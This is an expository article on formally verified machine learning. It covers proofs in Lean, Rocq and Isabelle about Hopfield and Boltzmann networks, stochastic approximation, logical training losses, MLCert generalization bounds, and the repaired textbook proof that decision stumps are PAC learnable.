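A network of three neurons with thresholds of 0 and weights w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −1 that starts at (−1, −1, −1) has an initial energy of 1.

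| Updated neuron | Weighted sum | New state | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 1, −1) | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | (1, 1, −1) | −3 |

No further update changes this state. The first row needs a separate argument because the state changes while the energy does not. In that case, the change always increases the number of 1s. Either way, the network can never return to a state it has left, and it has only finitely many states, so its state can change only finitely many times.

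The formalization also revealed that every neuron must keep being updated, a condition textbooks often leave out. If only neuron 1 is ever updated in the example, the network stays at (1, −1, −1) forever, although neuron 2 would change if it were updated. Cipollina and colleagues therefore assume that each neuron appears infinitely often in the update sequence. They also prove that a network of n neurons updated in a fixed cyclic order stabilizes within n · 2ⁿ updates. This bound is 24 for three neurons and about 10³² for a hundred, so it guarantees that larger networks stabilize, but not within a practical number of updates.

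The convergence theorem is about recall, during which the weights stay fixed. The weights are learned beforehand in one step by the Hebbian rule, which sets wᵤᵥ to the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their entries at u and v. Storing the single pattern (1, 1, −1) gives exactly the weights in the example. Cipollina and colleagues prove that if m < n patterns are stored and they are orthogonal (for any two of them, the products of corresponding entries add up to 0), then the weight matrix W satisfies W pⱼ = (n − m)pⱼ for each stored pattern pⱼ, which makes each pattern stable.

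For other patterns, they prove a formula with an extra disturbance term, which can make the network lose a stored pattern. Storing both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) gives w₁₂ = 2 and sets the other weights to 0. The third neuron then always receives 0 and becomes 1, so the network turns the second pattern into the first.

### Boltzmann machines and a single learning step

A Boltzmann machine uses the same energy but updates its neurons at random. Its activations are 0 and 1, and a neuron becomes 1 with probability

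1/(1 + e^((θᵤ − weighted sum)/T))

where T is a number called the temperature. If the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 2, the probability is 0.88 at T = 1 and only 0.55 at T = 10. The network never settles in one state, so the relevant question is how often it visits each state in the long run.

The main theorem is about a version that picks a neuron at random for each update. It has four parts:

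- The updates are reversible for the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each state a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Under this distribution, moves from one state to another are exactly as frequent as moves back.
- From every state, there is a positive probability of staying there.
- Every state can eventually lead to every other.
- Exactly one probability distribution stays unchanged under the updates.

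Together these imply that the Boltzmann distribution is the only stationary one. The accompanying text, but not the printed theorem, includes the claim that the network approaches this distribution from any starting state. The claim follows from the second and third parts of the theorem by a standard result about finite Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the present one). The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and for large networks it can be slow.

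Boltzmann learning adjusts the weights so that the network often visits states like the training patterns. Cipollina and colleagues treat the case of one pattern p and no hidden neurons, with the loss −log π(p), where π(p) is the pattern's probability under the Boltzmann distribution. They prove that the slope of log π(p) for the weight between u and v is

(pᵤpᵥ − average of aᵤaᵥ)/T

with the average taken over the Boltzmann distribution. The learning rule therefore strengthens a connection if its two neurons are active together in the pattern more often than when the network runs freely. They also prove that the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, and that a step in the learning direction lowers it unless the two statistics already agree.

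The proofs do not cover what happens over many training steps. Even this simple loss has no minimum, because π(p) can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. Training could therefore bring the loss ever closer to 0 while the weights grow without limit. Networks with hidden neurons and learning from a whole data set are also left for future work.

### Noisy steps toward a target

In stochastic gradient descent, the random batches add noise to every gradient. The mathematics of such noisy searches is called stochastic approximation, and Vajjha and colleagues formalized one of its central theorems in Rocq, which Aryeh Dvoretzky first proved in 1956. In its classical form for a single number, it is about a sequence

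Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Yₙ

in which Tₙ depends only on the values so far and Yₙ is noise. The sequence converges to a target θ with probability 1 if X₁ has finite variance and two conditions hold.

- Without the noise, each step makes enough progress: |Tₙ − θ| ≤ max(aₙ, (1 + bₙ)|Xₙ − θ| − cₙ). The numbers aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are not negative, aₙ tends to 0, the bₙ have a finite sum and the cₙ have an infinite one.
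- Given the past, the noise is 0 on average, and its variances have a finite sum.

For stochastic gradient descent with one weight, Tₙ is the weight after a step along the true gradient, and Yₙ is the step size times the error in the sampled gradient. Certigrad's theorem proves that sampled gradients are unbiased, which meets the requirement that the noise be 0 on average. The other requirements restrict the step sizes, which must shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the steps can reach a distant target. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

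A simple case is learning the average of a population from random samples z, with the loss (X − z)²/2. With step size 1/n, X is the average of the samples so far, and the theorem guarantees that it converges to the population's average. With a constant step size of 0.05, the second condition fails and X keeps fluctuating around that average, with a standard deviation about 16 percent of that of the samples.

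The progress condition is harder to satisfy for a network because it requires the noise-free steps to approach a single target from every point, and a network usually has many equally good choices of weights.

### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

Other theorems cover gradient descent without noise. The Lean library Optlib contains convergence theorems for gradient-based methods, and Chenyi Li and colleagues published its analysis of convex optimization in 2025. Cipollina and colleagues have prepared their Boltzmann loss for use with Optlib but have not yet connected the two.

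The standard theorem for a convex loss f assumes a minimum at some w* and a number L such that the gradient never changes by more than L times the change in the weights. If the step size η is at most 1/L, then after k steps

f(wₖ) − f(w*) ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2ηk)

For example, if training starts at distance 1 from w* with η = 0.05, the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum after 1,000 steps.

The two-weight network from the beginning, w₂ · max(0, w₁x), violates these assumptions. With the training example x = 2, y = 3, the weights (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of about 0.016, so the loss is not convex. There is also no suitable L. For a fixed positive w₁, the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ changes at a rate of 8w₁². This rate grows without limit as w₁ increases, so no single step size is safe everywhere.

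Without convexity, textbooks prove only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to 0, provided that L exists, the steps are small enough and the loss has a lower bound. The loss can still be large. If w₁ = −1 in the toy network, for example, the output is 0, the loss is 9 and both slopes are 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

Certigrad's experiment used the Adam optimizer, which adapts its steps to past gradients, and none of the theorems described here covers it. The theorems do show that a proof about a real network would need either a loss of a special shape or a separate argument that training stays in a region where their assumptions hold.

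### Turning a requirement into a loss

A proof can also guarantee that the training loss expresses what its designer wants. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) found discrepancies between a published method for logical losses and its Python code, which left out part of the loss for the "until" operator. They then defined both the logic and the loss in Isabelle and generated the program from those definitions.

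One of their requirements is that a moving object must always stay at least 0.1 away from the point (0.4, 0.4). In their logic, this is

□(0.1 ≤ d)

where d is the distance to the point and □ means "at every time step". The translation turns a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), which is 0 if the inequality holds and otherwise measures the violation. It turns □ into the maximum over all steps. For a path with distances 0.30, 0.06 and 0.20, the three violations are 0, 0.04 and 0, and the loss is 0.04.

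The maximum has no slope where its two arguments are equal. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot therefore replace max(a, b) with

s · log(e^(a/s) + e^(b/s))

which is smooth and approaches the true maximum as the positive number s shrinks. They proved two theorems in Isabelle:

- For every requirement and path, the loss tends to 0 as s tends to 0 exactly when the path meets the requirement.
- For every s > 0, their derivative program returns the correct slope of the loss for each value at each time step.

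Isabelle then generated OCaml code for the loss and its derivative, and PyTorch called this code during training. As with Certigrad, the proofs are about real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers.

In the experiment, a network learned to imitate a path of 100 points from a demonstrator. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot trained it first on the imitation loss alone and then on the sum of the imitation and logical losses. For the requirement above, the average logical loss over five runs fell from 0.0789 to 0.0239, while the imitation loss rose from 0.0047 to 0.0146. The new path went around the forbidden disk. The code was slow, and some tests took hours. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the formalization on tensors and made it at least ten times as fast.

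### Sound and unsound translations

Affeldt and colleagues found that two of the six translations they formalized in Rocq, Łukasiewicz and Yager, are unsound. The Łukasiewicz translation gives each statement a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It scores the false inequality 3 ≤ 2 at 0.8, and it scores "A or B" by adding the scores of A and B and capping the sum at 1, so the false statement "3 ≤ 2 or 3 ≤ 2" gets the top score. An earlier paper proof had treated Yager as sound by analogy with similar logics, and the attempt to formalize the argument revealed the mistake.

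Two further translations, DL2 and STL, are sound only for requirements without negation. STL also has a useful property called shadow-lifting: improving one part of an "and" improves the total score. A plain maximum, as in the example above, lacks this property because it depends only on the worst violation, so reducing the others does not improve the score. The earlier proof of shadow-lifting for STL covered only one of two difficult cases, and Affeldt and colleagues completed it.

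### Why the trained network can still break the rule

The soundness theorem applies to a given path and doesn't establish that training will find one that meets the requirement. The two losses can also conflict. Suppose a path has a single point, the demonstrator puts it at the centre of the disk, and the imitation loss is d², where d is the point's distance from the centre. If the logical loss has weight 0.1, the total loss is smallest at d = 0.05, which is inside the disk, so even a perfect optimizer would break the rule. With a weight of 0.2 or more, the total is smallest at the edge. Something similar happened in one of Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot's tests, where the path briefly entered a disk when the logical loss had weight 1 and avoided it when the weight was 4.

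The smoothed loss is also not enough to tell whether a path is acceptable. With s = 0.005, small smoothing errors add up over the path, so even a path of 100 points that stays far from the disk has a loss of 0.005 · log 101, or about 0.0231. A loss of 0.0239 could come from a path with 18 points exactly on the edge of the disk, which is allowed, or from one with a single point 0.014 inside the disk, which is not. In another test, the path had to stay below a line until it had moved far enough to the right. The final path had a loss of only 0.0207 but crossed the line slightly too early.

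The formula may also fail to capture the intention. When Chevallier, Smola and colleagues optimized the points of a path directly, the path sped up and jumped across the disk between two time steps. It satisfied the formula because no recorded point was inside the disk. After they added limits on speed and acceleration, the path took a wide arc around the disk. But their speed limit of 0.15 per step still allows a shortcut, because a straight step of that length can start and end on the edge of the disk and pass within about 0.066 of its centre.

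A user can avoid the smoothing problem for one finished path by evaluating the logical formula itself, which is either true or false. A guarantee for every starting point would require checking the trained network over the whole range of inputs, as Vehicle does with Marabou.

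## MLCert and error bounds for networks with finitely many weight settings

A designer can write "stay 0.1 away from this point" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for which images show a handwritten 7. In the talk *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart (2017) asked when an image classifier counts as correct. One answer he suggested was a proof that it generalizes to a well-specified distribution of inputs. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presented MLCert, a Rocq system for such proofs, and applied it to two networks trained in TensorFlow. MLCert's main theorem bounds a network's true error in terms of its training error. It relies on the fact that a computer can store only finitely many networks of a given shape.

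### One predictor chosen in advance

Suppose someone picks a predictor before drawing any data, and its true error is p. On each of m independent examples it makes a mistake with probability p, so its error on the sample is an average of m independent zeros and ones with expected value p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is misleadingly low:

Pr[true error > sample error + ε] ≤ e^(−2ε²m)

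For ε = 0.25, the right side is about 0.08 with 20 examples and about 1.4 · 10⁻¹¹ with 200.

One proof of the inequality uses the relative entropy

kl(a‖p) = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

which is 0 if a = p and grows as a and p move apart. The chance of a sample error of a or less, for a below p, is at most e^(−m · kl(a‖p)). Pinsker's inequality states that kl(a‖p) is at least 2(a − p)², and Hoeffding's inequality follows. As the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, the bound with kl is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's, and much tighter when the observed error is close to zero.

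### A union bound over every weight setting

Training selects a predictor that does well on the same examples used to measure its error, which breaks the assumption that the predictor was picked in advance. For example, if 1,000 predictors label examples by tossing a fair coin, each has a true error of 50 percent and only a 2 percent chance of making 5 or fewer mistakes on 20 examples. But at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly do so, and if training picks the best one, it will have a measured error of 25 percent or less.

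The remedy is to bound the chance that any predictor in the class looks much better than it is. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For a hypothesis class H with |H| members, the chance that some member's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is therefore at most

|H| · e^(−2ε²m)

With 200 examples, the 1,000 coin-tossers have a combined chance of at most 1.4 · 10⁻⁸ of producing a gap above 0.25. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form of the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H satisfies

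true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

Since this holds for all members at once, it holds for whichever one training returns.

If weights could be any real numbers, |H| would normally be infinite and the formula would give no finite bound, though VC dimension theory handles many such classes. A stored weight of b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, so N weights have at most 2^(bN) settings, and ln|H| is at most bN · ln 2. For 10,000 16-bit weights, this limit is about 110,900. With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 0.96, which is almost useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. With 2-bit weights, the gap falls to about 0.34.

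The gap in this formula depends much less on the confidence level than on the number of weights. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion leaves the gap at 0.34, to two decimals. Keeping the gap at 0.1 requires about 35 more training examples for each additional bit of weight, or about 555 for each additional 16-bit weight.

### The theorem in Rocq

MLCert describes a learner by two functions, one that predicts a label from the weights and an input, and one that updates the weights after an example. A short probabilistic program draws m examples, trains on them and keeps only the runs in which the training accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε. As in Certigrad, the program can also be read as an expectation operator. Discarded runs count as 0, so the average of the constant 1 over the program is the probability that a run is kept. Bagnall and Stewart prove that this probability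 is at most |H| · e^(−2ε²m) for every distribution of examples that MLCert can express.

MLCert's first example is the perceptron. The convergence proof by Murphy, Gray and Stewart bounds the number of mistakes it makes while training on linearly separable data. MLCert's theorem does not require separable data. It shows that training accuracy is unlikely to be far above true accuracy, but not that training succeeds. A perceptron with 10 inputs stores 11 numbers of 32 bits each. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem bounds the gap between its training accuracy and true accuracy at about 0.11. Rocq can translate the perceptron's training procedure into a Haskell program.

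Bagnall and Stewart's theorem for neural networks treats the training procedure as an unknown function from training sets to weights and holds for every such function, so they did not write the procedure in Rocq. A bug in TensorFlow's gradients would not affect the theorem, and would probably result in a network with a high training error. Certigrad's guarantee, by contrast, covers the gradients but not the error on new data. Generalization bounds can also be derived by proving that a small change in the training set changes the trained model only slightly. Bagnall and Stewart note that such bounds do not grow with the number of weight settings, but getting them would require verifying TensorFlow's own code.

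### Two networks for handwritten digits

The experiments used the digits in EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, with 240,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing. Each network has 784 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 7,940 weights. One version stores every weight in 16 bits. The other stores each weight as one of four 2-bit codes, and every layer has a shift and a scale that turn the codes into numbers. The codes 0 to 3 might become −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Training ran at 32-bit precision while simulating the coarser weights.

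The last two columns give the accuracy that MLCert's bounds guarantee, with δ set to one in a billion.

| Weights | Total bits | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Bound from training data | Bound from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is the better classifier but has the worse bound from training data, because the bound loosens as the number of bits grows and this network uses eight times as many. Both bounds are very loose, since training and test accuracy differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Counting equivalent weight settings only once would barely help. Reordering the 10 hidden neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so up to 3.6 million weight settings can describe the same function, but counting them as one would reduce the 15,944 bits by only about 22.

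More of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Keeping the relative entropy instead of replacing it with Pinsker's lower bound would raise the 2-bit network's guarantee from 77 to about 82 percent. Bagnall and Stewart suggest two other improvements: a representation that does not use bits for weights equal to zero, and a different family of bounds called PAC-Bayes.

### Testing a fixed network

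The bounds in the last column come from a second theorem in MLCert that applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single network. This theorem needs no union bound, so the gap doesn't depend on |H| or the number of weights. It is 0.016 for both networks, even though one has eight times as many bits.

When a network makes no mistakes in testing, an exact calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.0003 this is just under 5 percent, so a tester who sees no failures can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.012, about 40 times as high. Langford (2005) argued in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that researchers should report classification results using a test set bound.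 A limit of 0.0003 still allows 300 failures in a million uses, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation is valid only if no one used the test data to train or choose the network. If a network fails one of 10,000 tests, the 95 percent limit is about 0.00047. If its engineers then retrain it until it passes all 10,000, the limit of 0.0003 for zero failures does not apply, because they used those same tests to choose the new network. They need either new test data or a union bound that accounts for the choice. With a union bound, choosing among 1,000 networks that were all fixed in advance raises the Hoeffding gap only from 0.012 to 0.022.

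The number of tests must also be fixed in advance. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually see 10,000 successes in a row, even from an unreliable network. FormalSLT, a Lean library that Robert Sneiderman published in 2026, contains theorems about confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a team can check its results repeatedly.

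Bagnall and Stewart argue for computing a bound from training data instead of a test set because this avoids setting examples aside when data are scarce, at least for very small model classes, and because researchers too often break the independence of their test sets. The first reason applies narrowly. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a training bound reaches a gap of 0.1 only if all the weights together take up at most 24 bits, or twelve 2-bit weights. Setting aside 200 of the examples gives a gap of 0.087 for a network of any size, although it leaves only 800 for training. Their argument for formal proof itself is stronger. A bound proved in a proof assistant can be a premise in a larger proof, for example that a car with a neural brake controller stops safely with high probability.

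### What the guarantee rests on

Rocq checked the argument from Hoeffding's inequality to the bound for each type of network, but the proof uses several axioms. Two of these are Pinsker's inequality and Gibbs' inequality, which states that relative entropy is never negative. Both are textbook results with known proofs, so they are much safer to assume than an axiom invented for convenience. MLCert also assumes its vectors and floating-point numbers, their operations, and lemmas about how many values the vectors and numbers can have. If one of these lemmas gave too low a count, |H| would be too small and the bound too tight.

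The theorem also has hypotheses that Rocq cannot check for real data. The true accuracy must lie strictly between 0 and 1, which is a harmless restriction, and the examples must be independent. Independence is doubtful for handwritten digits, because one person usually writes several of them. Bagnall and Stewart mention other ways the guarantee can fail, such as an attacker tampering with the training data or the inputs changing after deployment. Tassarotti and colleagues point out that the distributions in MLCert are discrete. This is a minor limitation for images, whose pixels take finitely many values, and it avoids the measure theory needed for continuous data such as blood test measurements.

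A Python script imports a trained network by writing its TensorFlow weights into a Rocq source file, and generates the theorem for that type of network. Rocq then translates the network into OCaml. A small unverified program runs the translated network on the images and counts the correct answers, and another Python script averages the counts. The theorem that Bagnall and Stewart print for the 2-bit network includes the number of bits but neither 92.5 nor 77 percent. The 77 percent comes from subtracting the gap from a measured accuracy, so readers have to trust the translation, the counting program and the image files. For example, Rocq could not detect test images that were copies of training images.

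An import error matters less here than in the Isabelle project. If the script corrupted the weights, the result would be another network of the same type, and the theorem would cover that one too, whatever its accuracy. Rounding seems equally harmless, because the bound applies to whatever function the floating-point operations compute. Both points depend on people deploying the same OCaml program whose accuracy they measured. The original TensorFlow model might classify some images differently.

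### Bounds for particular networks since MLCert

No later formal proof seems to have given a tighter bound for a particular trained network. The project's code repository, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), requires Coq 8.8, was tested with TensorFlow 1.14, and was last updated in March 2021. Martin Zinkevich later published a Lean library with PAC theorems for finite classes. FormalSLT's *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* describes the first version of the FormalSLT library. It reports finite-class bounds that use only Lean's three standard axioms, so such bounds no longer require assuming Pinsker's inequality. It lists a generalization theorem for neural networks among the results it does not prove. *AI4SLT* (2026), another Lean development, applies its learning theory to least-squares regression.

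PAC-Bayes bounds are the most likely source of improvement. They replace ln|H| with the relative entropy between two distributions over networks, a prior chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound and a posterior that may depend on those data. A network from a region that the prior favoured then adds little to the bound, however many bits it has. Bagnall and Stewart planned to add such bounds to MLCert. The current version of FormalSLT includes general PAC-Bayes theorems, but its documentation does not claim to verify a complete machine learning system. Published results also suggest that the gains would be limited. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. On harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, a collection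 of small colour photographs, the method becomes equivalent to using a test set, with extra complications.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) avoids loose error bounds by certifying a measure associated with good generalization instead. The owner of a model proves that the measure has a certain value for the trained network. The certificate does not establish the connection between the measure and the network's error on new data.

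## Decision stumps and a gap in the textbook proof

MLCert's bound gives no limit for a class with infinitely many members, such as the threshold rules of the blood test, which learning theorists call decision stumps. Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that decision stumps are PAC learnable, using a direct argument that does not depend on the number of hypotheses.

Counting would work if a computer stored the threshold in 64 bits, but it would give a loose bound. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough for a finite class H if some hypothesis in H fits the labels perfectly. For 2⁶⁴ thresholds, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 980 examples, whereas the direct argument needs only 90.

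### The learner and its guarantee

The blood test's readings are nonnegative real numbers, and those at or below the unknown threshold t have label 1 (ill). The learner returns t̂, the largest reading with label 1, or 0 if there is none. If the readings are 1.2, 3.1, 3.7 and 6.0 and the first three patients are ill, then t̂ = 3.7. Suppose the true threshold is 4 and the population's readings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The rule then mislabels exactly the patients with readings between 3.7 and 4, so its true error is 3 percent.

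In the paper, the theorem is that for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, if

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, the returned rule has a true error of at most ε. The formula for n contains neither μ nor t, as PAC learnability requires. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the fraction is about 89.8, so n = 89.

In the Lean proof, however, n is one less than the number of examples. The proof stores the sample in the type `vec A n`, which holds n + 1 values, so n = 89 means 90 examples. The chance of a bad sample is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, and 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099, just below δ. The "− 1" in the formula accounts for the extra example.

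The paper's informal statement keeps the "− 1" but writes the sample as x₁, …, xₙ, which makes it slightly false. If the readings are uniform between 0 and 1 and t = 1, the chance of an error above 0.05 with 89 examples is 0.95⁸⁹, or about 0.0104. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives 28 patients, but the correct number is 29. The Lean theorem is sound, because Lean checked the version with n + 1. Being one patient short does no practical harm, but the slip occurred in translating the formal theorem back into ordinary mathematics, a step that no proof assistant checks.

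### The usual proof

Textbooks usually present this argument for rectangles in the plane, where the learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. A decision stump is the one-dimensional version, and its proof has four steps.

1. Every ill patient has a reading of at most t, so t̂ is never above t. The rule's only mistakes are therefore patients with t̂ < x ≤ t, who are ill but whom the rule calls healthy.
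2. If ill patients make up at most a share ε of the population, the error is at most ε for every possible sample.
3. Otherwise, choose θ so that the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. If at least one training reading lands in this interval, t̂ lies in it too. All the patients whom the rule mislabels then have readings in the interval, so the error is at most ε.
4. A single reading misses the interval with probability 1 − ε, so n independent readings all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Choose n large enough to make this at most δ.

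In the example with the uniform distribution and t = 4, the interval for ε = 0.05 runs from 3.5 to 4. The reading 3.7 is in this interval, so the error is at most 5 percent; the actual error is 3 percent.

For rectangles, the proof uses four strips, one along each side, each with probability ε/4. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives 4 ln(4/δ)/ε as a sufficient number of examples, which is 480 for the same ε and δ.

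### An interval that may not exist

The third step assumes that some interval has probability exactly ε. Tassarotti and colleagues give a counterexample. Let the reading be 0 or 1, each with probability ½, and let t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. An interval from a to 0.5 has probability ½ if a ≤ 0, because it then contains the reading 0. Otherwise it has probability 0, so no choice of a gives ¼.

Kearns and Vazirani's 1994 textbook justifies the step with a picture in which the edge of the interval moves until the interval encloses the right probability. This works if the probability changes smoothly, but the probability jumps when the edge passes a single reading that has positive probability. *Understanding Machine Learning* asks for strips of probability "exactly ε/4" in a hint to an exercise.

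Such jumps are common in practice. A laboratory instrument that rounds to one decimal place produces a limited set of readings, many of which have positive probability. But the theorem is still true for these distributions. In the counterexample, the learner always returns 0, because 0 is the only reading an ill patient can have, and the resulting rule makes no mistakes.

The flaw in Kearns and Vazirani's proof was already known, and the errata for the first printing of another textbook, by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, list it. Tim van Erven (2021) lists the corresponding problem with the exercise hint in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for 'Understanding Machine Learning'*. Mohri and colleagues define θ correctly in their own book, as Blumer and colleagues did in the original 1989 proof for rectangles, but neither work proves that this θ has the properties the argument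 needs. Mohri and colleagues call these properties "not hard to see", but proving them was the hardest part of the Lean development.

### The repair

The corrected definition is

θ = sup { d : Pr(d ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε }

where sup (supremum) means the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. Two inequalities replace the exact probability:

Pr(θ ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε and Pr(θ < x ≤ t) ≤ ε

They differ only in whether the interval includes θ itself. If the reading θ has probability 0, both probabilities equal ε and the textbook argument works as written.

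Suppose an instrument reports whole numbers, and 10 percent of patients have a reading of 1, 8 percent have a reading of 2, and the rest have 3 or more. Let t = 2.5 and ε = 0.1. The definition gives θ = 1. The interval from θ to t has probability 0.18 if it includes θ and 0.08 if it doesn't, so no interval ending at t has probability exactly 0.1.

The first inequality makes it likely that some training reading falls in the interval, since each reading misses it with probability at most 1 − ε (here the probability is 0.82 and the bound is 0.9). The second bounds the error when this happens. If some training reading is in the interval, then t̂ is at least θ, so the rule can mislabel only patients with readings strictly above θ. In the example, these are the patients with the reading 2, who make up 8 percent of the population.

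The supremum exists because the set contains 0 and no member is above t. To prove the first inequality, Tassarotti and colleagues take a sequence of points that increases to θ. The intervals from these points to t each have probability at least ε and shrink to the interval from θ to t. The probabilities of shrinking intervals converge to the probability of their limit, so the interval from θ to t also has probability at least ε. The proof of the second inequality is similar, but the points approach θ from above and the intervals grow.

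### Sampling, training and testing as a program

In their Lean proof, Tassarotti and colleagues separate the argument about θ from the specification of where the randomness comes from, the proof of what the learner does with any given sample, and the proof that the events in the theorem have probabilities.

Randomness enters twice, because both the training patients and the future test patient are random draws from μ. To describe this, the proof uses the Giry monad, a way to write probability distributions as if they were programs. Its operations "ret" (a fixed value) and "bind" (one random step after another) correspond to Certigrad's "det" and "compose". For a distribution μ and a rule f that gives a further distribution for each outcome x, bind assigns to an event A the probability

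∫ f(x)(A) dμ

which is the average, over all x, of the probability of A under f(x). For example, Tristan and colleagues draw a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then toss a coin that lands heads with probability p. Bind gives heads the probability ∫ p dp = ½. The integral is the one that Mathlib defines, so the proof does not need Certigrad's axioms.

The training procedure then becomes a short program:

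- draw n + 1 independent readings from μ;
- attach to each reading its true label under t;
- apply the learner to the labelled readings.

In Lean, this program is a probability distribution on thresholds. A separate definition for testing gives the true error of each threshold under μ. The final theorem is that the program's distribution assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the set of thresholds with error at most ε. These definitions show that the test patient is independent of the training sample, which informal accounts often leave implicit.

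Repeated use of bind builds the sample one reading at a time. The last step of the textbook proof multiplies the chances that each reading misses the interval, which requires the draws to be independent. In the chat thread *Lean, machine learning, and internships* (Tristan, 2019), Vajjha explains that he used a standard theorem of measure theory to prove that the distribution built this way is the usual product distribution, for which this multiplication is valid.

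### Two facts about the learner

Inside this program, the learner is an ordinary function without any randomness. It replaces every reading of a healthy patient with 0 and returns the largest number in the resulting list. The rest of the proof relies on two facts about it:

- the returned threshold is at most t;
- the returned threshold is at least as large as every reading with label 1.

The proofs of both properties are trivial and make up a very small part of the development. Tassarotti and colleagues note that an analogous theorem holds for any other stump learner with these properties. Such a learner could be a different program, such as one that sorts the readings first, but there are hardly any other rules it could use. The learner is not given t, which could equal the largest reading with label 1, so it must return that reading to have both properties in every case. A learner that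 chooses the midpoint between the highest ill reading and the lowest healthy one lacks the first property, although it would usually be more accurate for evenly distributed readings.

### Which events have a probability

Probability theory on the real numbers assigns probabilities only to the sets in a suitable collection, called a sigma-algebra, because it cannot simply assign one to every set. The sets in this collection are called measurable. The standard choice for real numbers is the Borel sigma-algebra, which contains all intervals and all sets built from them through complements and countable unions and intersections. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that map into it form a measurable set.

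The theorem is about the probability that the learner returns a good threshold. This probability is defined only if the samples that lead to a good threshold form a measurable set, so both the learner and the error function have to be measurable. Textbook proofs usually skip this. Measurability proofs take up about a quarter of the Lean development, and most are routine.

A threshold h below t has the error μ[0, t] − μ[0, h], where μ[0, h] is the probability of a reading between 0 and h. This probability never falls as h increases, so it is a measurable function of h. Mathlib lacked the standard result that every function that never falls is measurable, so Tassarotti and colleagues proved it.

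The main step in proving that the learner is measurable is to show that the largest entry of a list is a continuous function of the entries and therefore measurable. This conclusion uses the Borel sigma-algebra on lists of n + 1 numbers, but the proof also uses the product sigma-algebra, which combines the sigma-algebras of the separate entries. The two differ for some spaces, so the proof depends on the fact that they are the same for lists of real numbers.

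The choice of sigma-algebra also explains why the Lean learner returns a number. On paper, a learner returns a classifier, a function from readings to labels. Because this output is random, the set of possible outputs needs a sigma-algebra, but no general construction gives spaces of functions one that makes applying a function to an input measurable. Decision stumps avoid the problem because the threshold, a real number, determines the whole rule. A learner for neural networks of a fixed shape could return a list of weights for the same reason. The remark on measurability in *Understanding Machine Learning* requires only that each fixed hypothesis be measurable. This is not enough to make the learner measurable, and general hypothesis classes need further conditions.

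In later work, Tristan and colleagues automated some of these proofs. They proved the stump theorem again with a different representation, in which a program receives all its random numbers in advance as uniform draws between 0 and 1. The program then becomes an ordinary function that Lean can simplify by running it. For instance, a reading between 0 and 10 becomes 10u, where u is one of the draws. Their translator also combines proofs for the basic operations into a proof that the function is measurable. The method suits short programs best, since translation can make a program with complicated loops harder to understand.

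### How much the gap mattered

Tassarotti and colleagues warn against exaggerating the textbook errors. The theorem is true, the correct definition of θ had been in print since 1989, and each of the textbooks they discuss proves the result again later from general theorems. People had also found the flaw without a proof assistant. The formalization added a complete proof of the step that the correct accounts had left to the reader. The episode is good evidence that an error can survive in a well-known and widely read proof, but it does not cast doubt on the main results of learning theory.

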